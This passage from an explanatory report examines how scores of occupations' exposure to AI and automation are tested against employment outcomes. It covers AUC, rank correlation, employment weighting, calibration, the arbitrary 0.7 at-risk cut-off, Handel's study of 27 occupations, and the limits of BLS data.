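Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are right, can be even more misleading when one outcome is rare. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) compared exposure scores for single tasks with Anthropic's data on the use of Claude. Only 7.6% of the tasks they could match showed any use, so rating every task as unused would be 92% accurate but give no information about which tasks were used.

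### Measures that need no cut-off

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate all change with the cut-off. The AUC, which Frey and Osborne used to test their classifier against the hand labels, doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off because it combines results from all of them. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. When the outcome is decline, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen declining occupation has a higher score than a randomly chosen occupation that doesn't decline.

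For example, suppose two declining occupations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three growing ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The declining occupation scores higher in five of the six pairs of a declining and a growing occupation, all except 0.4 against 0.8, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 would raise recall from 50% to 100% but would not change the AUC.

Tied pairs count as half, so a score that gives every occupation the same value has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Ties also put coarse scores at a disadvantage. Mouchel and colleagues combined the ratings of seven AI models, and the combined score was better than Eloundou and colleagues' scores at ranking tasks that people use Claude for above other tasks. They found that part of this advantage came from their finer scale, since the older scores take only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Ties may also matter for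 Xu and colleagues' scores, since five of their ten highest-ranked occupations have the same probability, 0.6938.

The AUC treats decline as a yes-or-no outcome, so a fall of 0.3% counts as much as one of 30%. A rank correlation uses more of the information. The usual version, Spearman's, ranks the occupations once by score and once by projected decline, and then compares the ranks. If there are no ties, *n* is the number of occupations and *d* is the difference between an occupation's two ranks, it is

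ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose a score ranks five occupations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from highest to lowest risk, and BLS's projections rank the same occupations 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 from steepest to smallest decline. Four ranks differ by one, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Exactly reversed rankings would give −1.

Rank correlation suits the projections well because ranks depend only on the relative size of the projected changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026), suggests focusing on the direction and relative size of these changes instead of their exact values.

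Whether a rank correlation counts as high depends on what the score is compared with. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) introduces an exposure index built from language models' ratings and reports rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 with the scores of Felten and colleagues and of Eloundou and colleagues. Correlations with behaviour can be much lower. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), a different exposure score has a rank correlation of 0.28 with the share of workers who report using AI, across 333 occupations. The scores differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agreement between scores is a poor guide to how well they predict what workers do.

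### Counting workers instead of occupations

All the measures so far give every occupation the same weight. When Xu and colleagues' network gave customer service representatives a probability of 0.1%, the error counted as one miss in 29, although about 2.7 million people held that job in 2025. Equal weights make sense for testing how well a score classifies occupations, but estimating how many workers are in correctly classified occupations requires weighting each occupation by its employment.

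Researchers often do this with a regression, which fits a straight line through the data:

projected growth = *a* + *b* × score + error

The slope *b* is how much projected growth changes when the score rises by one unit. An ordinary regression finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. An employment-weighted regression first multiplies each squared error by the number of workers in the occupation, so the line fits large occupations more closely.

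Retail salespersons and telephone operators show how much the choice of weights can matter. With equal weights, their average projected decline in 2025–35 is about 14%. With employment weights it is 0.4%, because there are more than a thousand retail salespersons for every telephone operator. If a score put both occupations in its highest category and the other occupations grew by 4% on average, the gap between that category and the rest would be 18 percentage points with equal weights and 4.4 with employment weights. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a study can report both. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, reports regressions with each kind of weight for the same 754 occupations.

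The score itself can also include weights. Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's exposure measure, which reflects how often people in each occupation use Claude, and related it to BLS's projected growth. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in exposure went with a difference of 0.70 percentage points in projected growth. When they adjusted the measure to match the mix of occupations in the workforce and used the same projections, the difference fell to 0.38 points.

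A slope measures the size of a relationship, not how closely occupations follow it. A score with a steep slope can still be wrong about most individual occupations if they are widely scattered around the line, so it helps to report the slope with a correlation or the share of variation the score accounts for.

### Why calibration needs a date

If a score is presented as a probability, it should also be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives ten occupations an 80% chance of losing jobs by 2035. About eight of them should then lose jobs, and if only three do, the probabilities were probably too high. In practice, such a test needs many more than ten occupations.

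Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every probability would leave the AUC and the rank correlation unchanged but make a well-calibrated score badly calibrated. Conversely, if 20% of occupations decline, a forecaster who gives every occupation a 20% probability of decline is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them.

A calibration test requires an observable event and a date by which it should happen. Frey and Osborne's probabilities have neither, since they concern what machines could do and come with no firm date.

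The missing date greatly affects how much automation to expect. Suppose an occupation has a 90% chance of being automated over some period, and its chance of being automated in any year, if it hasn't been already, is constant. If the period is ten years, 68% of such occupations should be automated within five years. If it is forty years, 25% should be. Any share between 25% and 68% would be compatible with a 90% chance over some period.

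Xu and colleagues also don't say when their probabilities apply. Taken literally, a probability of about 0.7 for each of the 230 at-risk occupations means that machines should eventually take over about 160 of them. Comparing the probabilities with projections for 2030 suggests a date, but Xu and colleagues never say that the probabilities refer to that year.

Researchers can still test the order of the scores. Frey and Osborne's "rough timeline" implies that occupations with high probabilities should be automated before those with low ones. A rank correlation or an AUC could test this at any date, but neither would show whether the probabilities themselves were right. Researchers would also need a way to tell that an occupation had been automated, and a fall in employment is only an indirect sign of that.

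## How does the cut-off change the number of jobs called at risk?

Researchers can check the order of their scores without a cut-off, but they need one to say how many jobs are at risk. Many have followed Frey and Osborne in using 0.7. There is no theoretical reason to choose 0.7 over 0.5 or 0.9, and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 removes about a third of all US employees from the at-risk group.

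### Where 0.7 came from

Frey and Osborne sorted occupations into high, medium and low risk using cut-offs at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and gave no reason for either number. The high-risk group held 47% of US employment, the medium group 19% and the low group 33%. A cut-off of 0.5 would have been more obvious, because above it their formula makes an occupation more likely to be labelled automatable than not. It would also have raised the high-risk share of employment from 47% to almost two-thirds.

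Later researchers often kept the 0.7 cut-off or, like Xu and colleagues, chose one very close to it. Studies whose scores mean different things aren't comparable, even if they use the same cut-off.

Coelli and Borland call the choice of cut-off "necessarily arbitrary". They recalculated the at-risk share at cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95, using Frey and Osborne's probabilities and those from two models of their own, fitted to the same 70 labels and nine traits. The first model is a logit, in which the hidden value *f* rises or falls in proportion to each trait. The second is a non-linear logit, which adds the squares of the traits and some interactions between them. The table shows the share of US employees in occupations above each cut-off. The share at 0.7 is 48.2% rather than Frey and Osborne's 47% because Coelli and Borland left out the self-employed.

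| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne | Logit | Non-linear logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.60 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.80 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

With Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the number of jobs called at risk falls most steeply between cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.95, where accountants and waiters (both 0.94) and retail salespersons (0.92) drop out. The cut-off also changes how the models rank, since Frey and Osborne's probabilities put more workers at risk than either logit at 0.6 but fewer than either at 0.7.

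### Why the shape of the distribution matters

Raising a cut-off only affects workers whose occupations score between the old value and the new one. In the non-linear logit, 5.6% of employees are in occupations that score between 0.5 and 0.9, so the choice of cut-off within that range hardly matters. With Frey and Osborne's probabilities, 33% of employees are in that range. About 66% of employment is in occupations that score above 0.3 and about 64% in those above 0.5, so any cut-off between those values would have given nearly the same share of jobs at risk, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the share by 16 percentage points.

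The non-linear logit's at-risk share barely changes with the cut-off, probably because the model is overconfident. It has about 20 terms and only 70 labels to fit, so it can separate occupations labelled 1 from those labelled 0 almost completely. It will then give probabilities near 0 or 1 to occupations that nobody labelled. A stable share is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

Fitting a logistic model to yes-or-no labels pushes each predicted probability as close to 0 or 1 as the occupation's traits allow. If the traits separate the two groups well, most probabilities end up near the extremes. If the traits carried no information, every occupation would get the average label, which is 0.53 in Frey and Osborne's data. A fractional model is fitted to values between 0 and 1, such as the share of experts who think machines could do a job. Its predictions usually form a bell shape, with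 few high values.

### One survey, two headlines

Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, compared the two approaches using one set of expert opinions. Over the winter of 2017–18, they asked 35 machine-learning specialists and industry representatives to judge 100 common occupations in Austria. The experts answered yes or no on whether technology would take over a significant part of each occupation's characteristic tasks within ten years.

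For the yes-or-no model, Stephany and Lorenz labelled an occupation only if at least 75% of the experts agreed. Cashiers were labelled 1 because 90% said yes, and childcare workers were labelled 0 because only 3% did. Accountants, at 63%, got no label, like more than half of the other occupations. The fractional model used the percentages themselves, so accountants counted as 0.63. Stephany and Lorenz then related both versions to the tasks that individual workers reported in PIAAC, an international survey of adults' skills, and predicted a probability for each worker.

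Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, a revised version of the study, give these results for Austria:

| Model | Agreement needed for a label | Tasks used | Workers above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 90% | Each worker's own | 57% |
| Logit | 75% | Each worker's own | 45% |
| Logit | 50% | Each worker's own | 24% |
| Fractional | No labels | Each worker's own | 12% |
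| Fractional | No labels | Median for the occupation | 20% |

The logit and fractional models ranked broad occupational groups in nearly the same order, with clerical workers first in both. The headline share of jobs at risk can therefore be 45% or 12%, even with the same experts and almost the same ranking.

The agreement rule acts as a second cut-off that readers won't notice if they see only the final percentage. When the rule requires 50% agreement, accountants get a 1 and pharmacists a 0, although the experts were divided about both. Occupations with similar tasks then have opposite labels, and the predicted probabilities move towards the middle. At 90%, only clear-cut cases remain, and the probabilities move towards the extremes. Frey and Osborne also labelled only the occupations they were most confident about, which may have contributed to the two peaks in their distribution of probabilities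 as much as the yes-or-no format did.

Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower shares more plausible, partly because the fractional model's predictions correlated at 0.68 with data it had not been fitted to, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the logit model. But the two models predict different versions of the experts' opinions, so these correlations are not strictly comparable. Stephany and Lorenz had also reported a better fit for the logit model in 2021.

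### Do differences between workers explain the 9%?

The best-known challenge to the 47% also comes from a fractional model. In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn related Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the tasks that US workers reported in PIAAC, and predicted a probability of automation for each worker. Both peaks of the distribution moved towards the middle, and only 9% of workers had a probability of at least 0.7.

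Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn attribute their lower estimate mainly to differences between workers in the same occupation. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespersons were given 0.92, but only 4% of them can do so. The figures for clerks do show variety within an occupation. But since 96% of salespersons have to work with other people, they are much alike in this respect, and 0.92 may be too high for the whole occupation.

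Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's main evidence is a test described in *Digitalization and the Future of Work* (2019). The share of US workers above the cut-off was 38% when they gave each worker the median tasks of the occupation, and 9% when they used each worker's own tasks in the same model. By this reckoning, differences within occupations explain 29 points of the 38-point gap between the 47% estimate and the 9% estimate, and data and method explain the other nine.

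Coelli and Borland blame the survey's 39 broad occupational groups instead. But Arntz and colleagues point out that Nedelkoska and Quintini, two OECD researchers, had data on 440 occupations and still put only 10% of US workers at high risk, so broad groups are probably not the main explanation. Nedelkoska and Quintini also worked from Frey and Osborne's 70 yes-or-no labels, so such labels don't always produce a large high-risk group. The tasks that individual workers report may predict the labels less well than O\*NET's ratings of whole occupations, which would keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

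The Austrian results suggest that both the model and the differences between workers affect the share of jobs called at risk. Changing the model lowered the share from 45% to 12%, while using workers' own tasks instead of medians lowered it from 20% to 12%. In 2021, Stephany and Lorenz attributed the gap between earlier studies mainly to the choice of model, but the 2023 version accepts both explanations.

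Differences between workers don't automatically lower the at-risk share. Suppose two occupations of equal size have typical probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65. If every worker has their occupation's typical probability, half of all workers are above 0.7. If workers are instead spread evenly up to 0.2 on either side, 62.5% of the first occupation and 37.5% of the second are above 0.7, which is still half overall. A fall from 38% to 9% therefore needs some further cause, possibly the use of medians. If 60% of an occupation's workers never do a certain task, the median worker never does it, and the calculation treats the whole occupation as never doing it. This can make occupations look more extreme than they are, which may explain some of the 29-point fall.

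### One job in seven, or nearly half

The cut-off matters more when many scores are in the middle, as they are in Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates for 32 countries in *Automation, skills use and training*. IZA World of Labor (2018), an economics website, reports that 14% of jobs had a probability above 0.7 and a further 32% had one between 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 would therefore more than triple the at-risk share, from 14% to 46%. The same change raises the share by only a third for Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Reporting both bands at least lets readers see the share at each cut-off.

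IZA World of Labor takes the middle band to mean that machines could do a significant share of the tasks in these jobs. That doesn't follow from the number alone, because a probability of 0.6 doesn't mean that machines could do 60% of the tasks.

A high cut-off can also exaggerate differences between countries. In the 2016 OECD study, 6% of workers in South Korea and 12% in Austria had jobs with an automation probability above 0.7. If the probabilities in both countries followed bell curves of the same width, averages less than 0.4 standard deviations apart would produce this gap.

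### Absolute, relative and task-share cut-offs

A cut-off of 0.7 is absolute because it is a fixed score. A relative cut-off instead labels a fixed proportion of occupations. Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* sorts 41 work activities by their exposure to AI and ranks 873 occupations by the relative importance of the highly exposed activities. It calls the top quarter, about 218 occupations, the most exposed. The least exposed are the top quarter of a separate ranking, based on activities with low exposure. One occupation, servicers of coin, vending and amusement machines, is in both groups.

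A relative cut-off fixes the at-risk share in advance, regardless of what the technology can do. If 12 occupations have scores from 0.05 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05, and better technology then raises every score by 0.30, the at-risk share stays the same.

| Cut-off | At risk before | At risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.60 or more | 1 of 12 (8%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Top quarter | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
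| Top third | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

If researchers label the top quarter of occupations "highly exposed", the figure of a quarter follows from their cut-off and is not a finding. The share of workers in those occupations can still be informative, because a quarter of occupations may account for far more or far less than a quarter of jobs.

Relative cut-offs work better for comparing groups, for example to see whether employment grew more slowly in the most exposed occupations. They don't depend on the scale of the score. Yin, Vu and Persico found large differences in average exposure between AI models. These differences could completely change the result with an absolute cut-off, but they wouldn't change which occupations are in the top quarter if the models ranked the occupations in the same order. Readers also know the base rate in advance, so they can work out how many matches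 to expect by chance.

When a score counts tasks, the cut-off is often a share of those tasks. For example, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models. Someone with 20 equally important tasks would be included if two were affected. The estimate also depends on an earlier cut-off, which is how much time a model must save before a task counts as affected.

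More recent studies use a stricter standard. Dawoud, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions*, scored 9,978 Egyptian job postings by the weighted share of tasks that generative AI could do. They classed a posting as high risk at 60% or more and medium risk from 30% to 60%, "following established conventions" that they don't name, and found 20.9% of postings at high risk. Primary tasks have a weight of 60%, secondary tasks 30% and ancillary tasks 10%. If these are totals for each kind of task, a posting would score exactly 60% if AI could do all of its primary tasks and none of the others, which would give the cut-off a concrete meaning that 0.7 lacked.

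In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) apply the same two cut-offs to a different score. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities for what AI can do and for the harm a failure could cause. A formula converts each pair of ratings into a value between 0 and 1. Each task gets the lowest value among its activities, and the occupation's score is the average of its tasks, weighted by importance. Of 923 occupations, 4.4% scored at least 0.60, 44.2% scored between 0.30 and 0.60, and 51.4% scored below 0.30. Only data scientists and editors scored above 0.70, so Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.70 would have put just those two occupations (0.2%) in the top group.

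Gao and Huang contrast their results with the 47% and conclude that commercial risk greatly reduces the number of vulnerable jobs. But the 47% is the share of workers above 0.7 on a probability, while their 4.4% is the share of occupations above 0.60 on a weighted average. These differences could produce a large gap even if commercial risk had no effect. Their ranking depends less on the exact formula than their counts do. A more lenient or stricter formula raised or lowered the scores, but the new rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the original.

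An occupation can also have a high risk score when only a small share of its work is automatable. According to the OECD paper *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, only 18% to 27% of the skills and abilities needed in the occupations at highest risk are highly automatable. Those occupations would be at the top of a relative ranking but would fall below a 60% cut-off applied to skills and abilities. Using more bands adds more cut-offs, such as the boundaries between BLS's four exposure categories, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

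### What a split loses

An at-risk label treats scores of 0.71 and 0.99 as the same and scores of 0.69 and 0.71 as different. This makes it harder to detect a relationship with employment. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and employment growth falls steadily as the score rises. Let *p* be the share of occupations labelled at risk, *z* the distance of the cut-off from the average in standard deviations, and φ(*z*) the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Then

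correlation of growth with the label = correlation of growth with the score × φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The last factor is 0.80 if the label covers the top half of occupations, 0.73 for the top quarter and 0.58 for the top tenth. A measure's squared correlation is the share of variation it explains, so these labels explain 64%, 54% and 34% of the variation that the full score could. If the relationship is weak, splitting at the middle has about the same effect as discarding more than a third of the data.

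Replacing probabilities with a high-risk label loses less information when most of them are already close to 0 or 1. Even so, in Coelli and Borland's comparison, the label accounted for only half as much of the variation in later employment growth as the full probabilities did.

Cut-offs also let researchers choose, knowingly or not, the result they prefer. A researcher who tries ten cut-offs and reports the one with the best match will overstate how well the score predicts employment. If employment fell only above a certain score, a split would describe the data better than a straight line, but researchers should then test for that point instead of assuming it.

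### When a split is justified

Sometimes people have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer retraining to the workers in an occupation. The best cut-off then depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* now be the probability that a worker's job will disappear, *F* the cost of retraining someone who didn't need it, and *M* the cost of failing to retrain someone who did. Retraining has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which means when

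*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If needless retraining wastes $2,000 and a missed worker loses $8,000, the cut-off should be 0.2. A cut-off of 0.7 would be right only if a false alarm cost about 2.3 times as much as a miss. That seems unlikely for retraining, though it could be true of advice to leave a profession.

The rule requires a calibrated probability, which neither Frey and Osborne's scores nor a share of exposed tasks can provide. Researchers would first have to estimate from past outcomes how often jobs with a given score disappear. A programme with money for only 50 occupations only needs to rank occupations by expected benefit and take the top 50. A relative cut-off makes sense here because the budget sets it.

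### How to report a cut-off

Researchers who publish an at-risk share should say why they chose the cut-off and whether they chose it before comparing the scores with employment. They should also say whether the share refers to workers or occupations, and name the large occupations that have scores close to the cut-off. If they test the at-risk label against projections or later employment, they should also report the result for the full score.

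Most importantly, studies should show how the share of jobs called at risk changes across a range of cut-offs, in a graph or a short table. For Frey and Osborne's probabilities, even one sentence would have helped: 64% of US employees are in occupations that score above 0.5, 48% above 0.7 and 31% above 0.9.

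## What counts as a predicted decline having happened?

After using a cut-off to classify occupations as at risk, researchers need a rule for deciding whether those occupations declined. They can define decline as lost jobs or slow growth, choose different start and end years, and measure employment, hiring, unemployment or wages. These choices can change the result as much as the cut-off does.

### Handel's 27 occupations

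Writers on automation often name jobs they expect machines to take over soon. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Michael Handel of BLS (2022) collected the examples from four well-known works: Frey and Osborne's study, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*, Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* and a 2017 McKinsey report. His tables follow 27 occupations, which accounted for about a fifth of US jobs.

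Handel split the list into two groups. He thought earlier computers had hardly affected ten of the occupations, including truck drivers, janitors and interpreters, so a decline there would more likely be due to newer AI and robots. Older technology such as websites and office software had already affected the other 17, including cashiers, computer programmers and ticket agents. If AI was speeding up job losses, the first group should have started to fall behind after 2008, and the second should have done worst.

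| Growth in employment | 1999–2009 | 2008–18, projected | 2008–18, actual | 2019–29, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US occupations | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Ten affected mainly by newer AI | 10.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| 17 also affected by older computing | 7.1% | 7.1% | 2.7% | −1.8% |
| All 27 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 1.6% |

The ten grew about twice as fast as the average in 2008–18. The 17 grew 3.4 percentage points less than average in the first decade and 3.9 points less in the second, and BLS expected a gap of 5.5 points in 2019–29. The gap widens slowly, and Handel concludes that there was no general acceleration of job loss. He also looked at the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018, which include typists, switchboard operators and sewing machine operators. Most of the losses seem to reflect older technology, trade and offshoring.

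An earlier talk by Handel, *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, covers the whole economy. It uses an index of dissimilarity, which is half the sum of the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring their signs:

*D* = ½ Σ |later share − earlier share|

*D* is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. Handel found smooth, gradual change between 1999 and 2018, with no consistent acceleration.

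This is good evidence against the claim that mass displacement had begun by 2018. It is weaker evidence about Frey and Osborne's scores, because writers picked the 27 occupations as examples to make a point, and 2018 is early to test a claim about "perhaps a decade or two". The last column of the table contains only projections, so it doesn't show what happened in the 2020s.

### One prediction, five verdicts

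Suppose someone had predicted in 2008 that all these occupations would decline. Handel's table has 2008–18 figures for 26 of them, because BLS did not count public relations specialists separately in its projections until 2019. How many of the 26 predictions came true depends on what "decline" means.

| Definition of decline, 2008–18 | Occupations | Share of the 26 | Share of their 2008 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
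| Grew less than BLS had projected | 18 | 69% | 64% |
| Grew less than the 6.6% average | 16 | 62% | 57% |
| Lost any jobs | 12 | 46% | 22% |
| Lost at least 5% of jobs | 7 | 27% | 9% |
| Lost at least 25% of jobs | 4 | 15% | 3% |

The prediction therefore looks mostly right, half right or mostly wrong, depending on what counts as a decline. Landscaping is one of the 12 occupations that lost jobs, but it only fell from 1,205,800 jobs to 1,205,200, a change far too small to be meaningful. Nine of the 12 are in the group that older computing had already affected (Handel writes 11, but his table shows nine).

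Growing less than average is the same as losing share of total employment. When total employment is growing, defining decline as a loss of share always gives at least as many declines as counting only the occupations that lost jobs. This definition suits the claim that technology shifts demand away from an occupation, because it removes the effect of population growth. But it is easy to meet, since many occupations grow less than average in any decade. A loss of jobs is closer to what most people mean by decline, but a strong economy can hide the effect of automation by adding jobs in all occupations.

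Comparing an occupation's growth with its official projection shows whether the prediction added anything to what BLS already expected. Of the 26 occupations, 18 fell short of their projections, partly because BLS overestimated total employment growth by 3.5 percentage points. If each projection is lowered by that amount, 15 still fall short.

Handel defines a steep decline as a 25% job loss per decade because that compounds to a 44% loss over 20 years, close to Frey and Osborne's 47%. But the 47% is the share of all jobs that were in high-risk occupations. If machines took over those jobs, the occupations would lose all their employment. The 25% standard is a reasonable definition of a steep decline, but it does not follow from Frey and Osborne's study.

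Each definition of decline also needs a base rate, meaning the share of occupations in general that meet it. Of the 669 occupations Handel followed from 1999 to 2018, 42% shrank, and 15% shrank by at least 25% per decade. Among the occupations that the automation writers named, the shares were 46% and 15%. The comparison is rough because the periods and data differ, but it suggests that being a famous example of automation was a very weak predictor of whether an occupation would shrink.

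### Occupations or jobs

The 12 shrinking occupations make up 46% of the list but held 22% of its jobs. Average growth was 1.1% with every occupation weighted equally and 7.5% with occupations weighted by their number of jobs. Most of the difference comes from three large occupations that grew by more than a quarter: fast food workers, customer service representatives, and labourers who move freight and stock. Together they added 2.3 million jobs.

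Weighting all occupations equally tends to make steep declines look more common, because most occupations are small and small occupations change faster. The median occupation had about 54,000 jobs in 2019, and the largest fifth of occupations held 78% of all jobs. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs in 1999, 13% of jobs were in occupations that later shrank by at least 25% per decade, compared with 5% among occupations with more than 250,000 jobs.

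Weighting by employment usually moves the result towards modest change, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a few large occupations. If BLS moved customer service representatives into another category, the weighted result for Handel's list would change noticeably, while the count of shrinking occupations would stay the same.

### Start and end years

Handel's figures for the tax preparation industry show how much the choice of years can matter. Some writers have blamed tax software for destroying jobs there. Employment rose until 2009 and then fell, and it peaks every February before the filing deadline.

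| Change in jobs | 2001–19 | 2009–19 |
|---|---|---|
| February peak | +2% | −30% |
| Annual average | +29% | −14% |

The February figures from 2009 onward could support the claim that software destroys these jobs, while annual averages from 2001 onward could support the opposite claim.

A recession at the start or end of the period studied distorts employment changes across the whole economy. Starting at the bottom of a recession makes later growth look strong and hides declines, while ending there shows declines that technology didn't cause. Handel started his second period in 2008 partly because the recession had affected employment much more by 2009. He used the 2019–29 projections rather than the 2020–30 set to avoid the pandemic. Researchers can reduce the distortion by comparing years at similar points in the business cycle, or by repeating the analysis without 2020 and 2021.

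The start year also matters when judging the effects of recent AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Comparing early 2022 with 2024 would treat the whole fall as if it came after ChatGPT and make AI look more harmful than it was.

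### When the categories change

An occupation's recorded employment can fall because officials have changed how the occupation is defined. The US government issued new versions of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) in 2000, 2010 and 2018. If a revision splits an occupation, some workers move to a new code and the old occupation appears to decline. If it merges occupations or widens a definition, the resulting occupation appears to grow.

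BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives computer programmers as an example. When BLS's occupational survey adopted the SOC in 1999, it added separate categories for software engineers, whom employers may previously have reported as programmers. In 2010, the definition of market research analysts widened to include people who create marketing campaigns. Data scientists first got their own code in the 2018 revision, so the survey has no figures for them before May 2021.

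One solution is to keep only the occupations whose codes stayed comparable. Handel could follow 669 of the 821 occupations in the 2000 SOC this way. He also left some apparent declines out of his list of the largest job losses, such as those for chief executives and executive secretaries, because BLS had changed how it coded these jobs to deal with inflated job titles. But dropping changed codes can make employment look more stable than it was, because officials often create new codes for kinds of work that are changing fast.

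The alternative is to merge codes until each group covers the same work in every year. This keeps more workers in the analysis but loses detail. If programmers are scored as highly exposed and software developers as less exposed, a combined group needs an average score, and the results no longer show workers moving from one job to the other. Researchers should try both methods, because the two methods produce different errors.

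### Why the occupational wage survey reacts slowly

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey is the most detailed source of US employment by occupation and covers about 830 occupations. BLS designed it to give a detailed picture of one point in time and "does not encourage" using it to track change.

The main reason is that each year's estimates combine three years of data. BLS surveys a new panel of roughly 187,000 workplaces every May and November, and needs six panels to cover small occupations and areas. According to BLS's *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the May 2025 figures use panels from November 2022 to May 2025. BLS adjusts total employment to recent payroll records, but how it divides jobs among occupations still depends partly on the older panels.

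Suppose an occupation's share of an industry's jobs falls suddenly from 10% to 7% in early 2024. If all six panels counted equally, the estimated share would be 9.5% in May 2024, 8.5% in May 2025, 7.5% in May 2026 and 7% in May 2027. The sudden fall would look gradual, and a researcher who checked the May 2025 estimate would see only half of it.

Estimates one year apart share four of their six panels, and only estimates at least three years apart share none. Even the May 2025 estimates include a panel from mid-November 2022, about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The survey is therefore biased towards showing little change in the first years of a new technology.

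Other changes affect longer comparisons. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* lists a new estimation method in 2021 and hybrid occupation codes in 2010–11 and 2019–20, when BLS was moving between versions of the SOC. BLS's *OEWS MB3 Estimates* apply the newer method to data from May 2015 to May 2020, so researchers can avoid the break in method but not the change in occupation codes. The pandemic also lowered response rates in 2020 and 2021.

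The survey also leaves out the self-employed, private households and most farms, whereas the employment figures in BLS's projections include them. The survey counted 888,000 maids and housekeepers in 2009, but the projections data had 1,498,000 in 2008. Joining the two series would show a 41% drop in one year. Handel's table uses the survey for 1999–2009 and the projections data for later periods, so comparisons between its columns are safer for office workers than for cleaners or farmworkers.

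Researchers who need faster data often use the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, or records from the payroll company ADP. The household survey includes the self-employed, but its much smaller sample makes narrow groups hard to study. ADP's records are detailed but cover only its clients. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) uses these records to compare young workers in more and less exposed jobs, and reports larger gaps than national surveys show. A result that appears in only one source may reflect who is in the sample.

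### Employment, hiring, unemployment or wages

Employment is the natural measure of whether jobs have disappeared, but it changes slowly because firms can cut staff by not replacing people who leave. If an occupation has 1,000 workers, and the 200 who leave each year are normally replaced, then hiring only 150 people reduces hiring by 25% but employment by just 5% in the first year. Hiring is therefore a better early signal, though it also reacts strongly to interest rates and the business cycle. Job postings are a less reliable measure than hiring because a firm can advertise a job it never fills.

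Unemployment figures can completely miss an occupation's decline. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job isn't counted in any occupation's unemployment. Neither is a telemarketer who retires or finds work in a shop. The national unemployment rate is even less informative. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) points out that trade policy and the business cycle can obscure the effects of AI there, which is why researchers usually compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones.

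Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (2026) notes that AI could lower pay for some workers and raise it for others, so an average change near zero could hide large effects in both directions. Average pay also shifts when the mix of workers changes. If an occupation has five juniors on $40,000 and five seniors on $80,000, average pay is $60,000. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to $65,000 although nobody has had a raise.

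Whether a predicted decline appears to have happened can depend on which kind of employment is measured. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), a rise of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall of about 7% in part-time employment and 8% in employment of people under 30. The associated fall in full-time employment was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

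It therefore makes sense to test several outcomes, as EIG, a US think tank, does in *AI and Jobs* (2025) with five exposure measures. But more tests produce more false alarms. If someone tests four outcomes against five exposure measures and no real relationship exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 tests will be significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests are independent.

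### Showing every reasonable result

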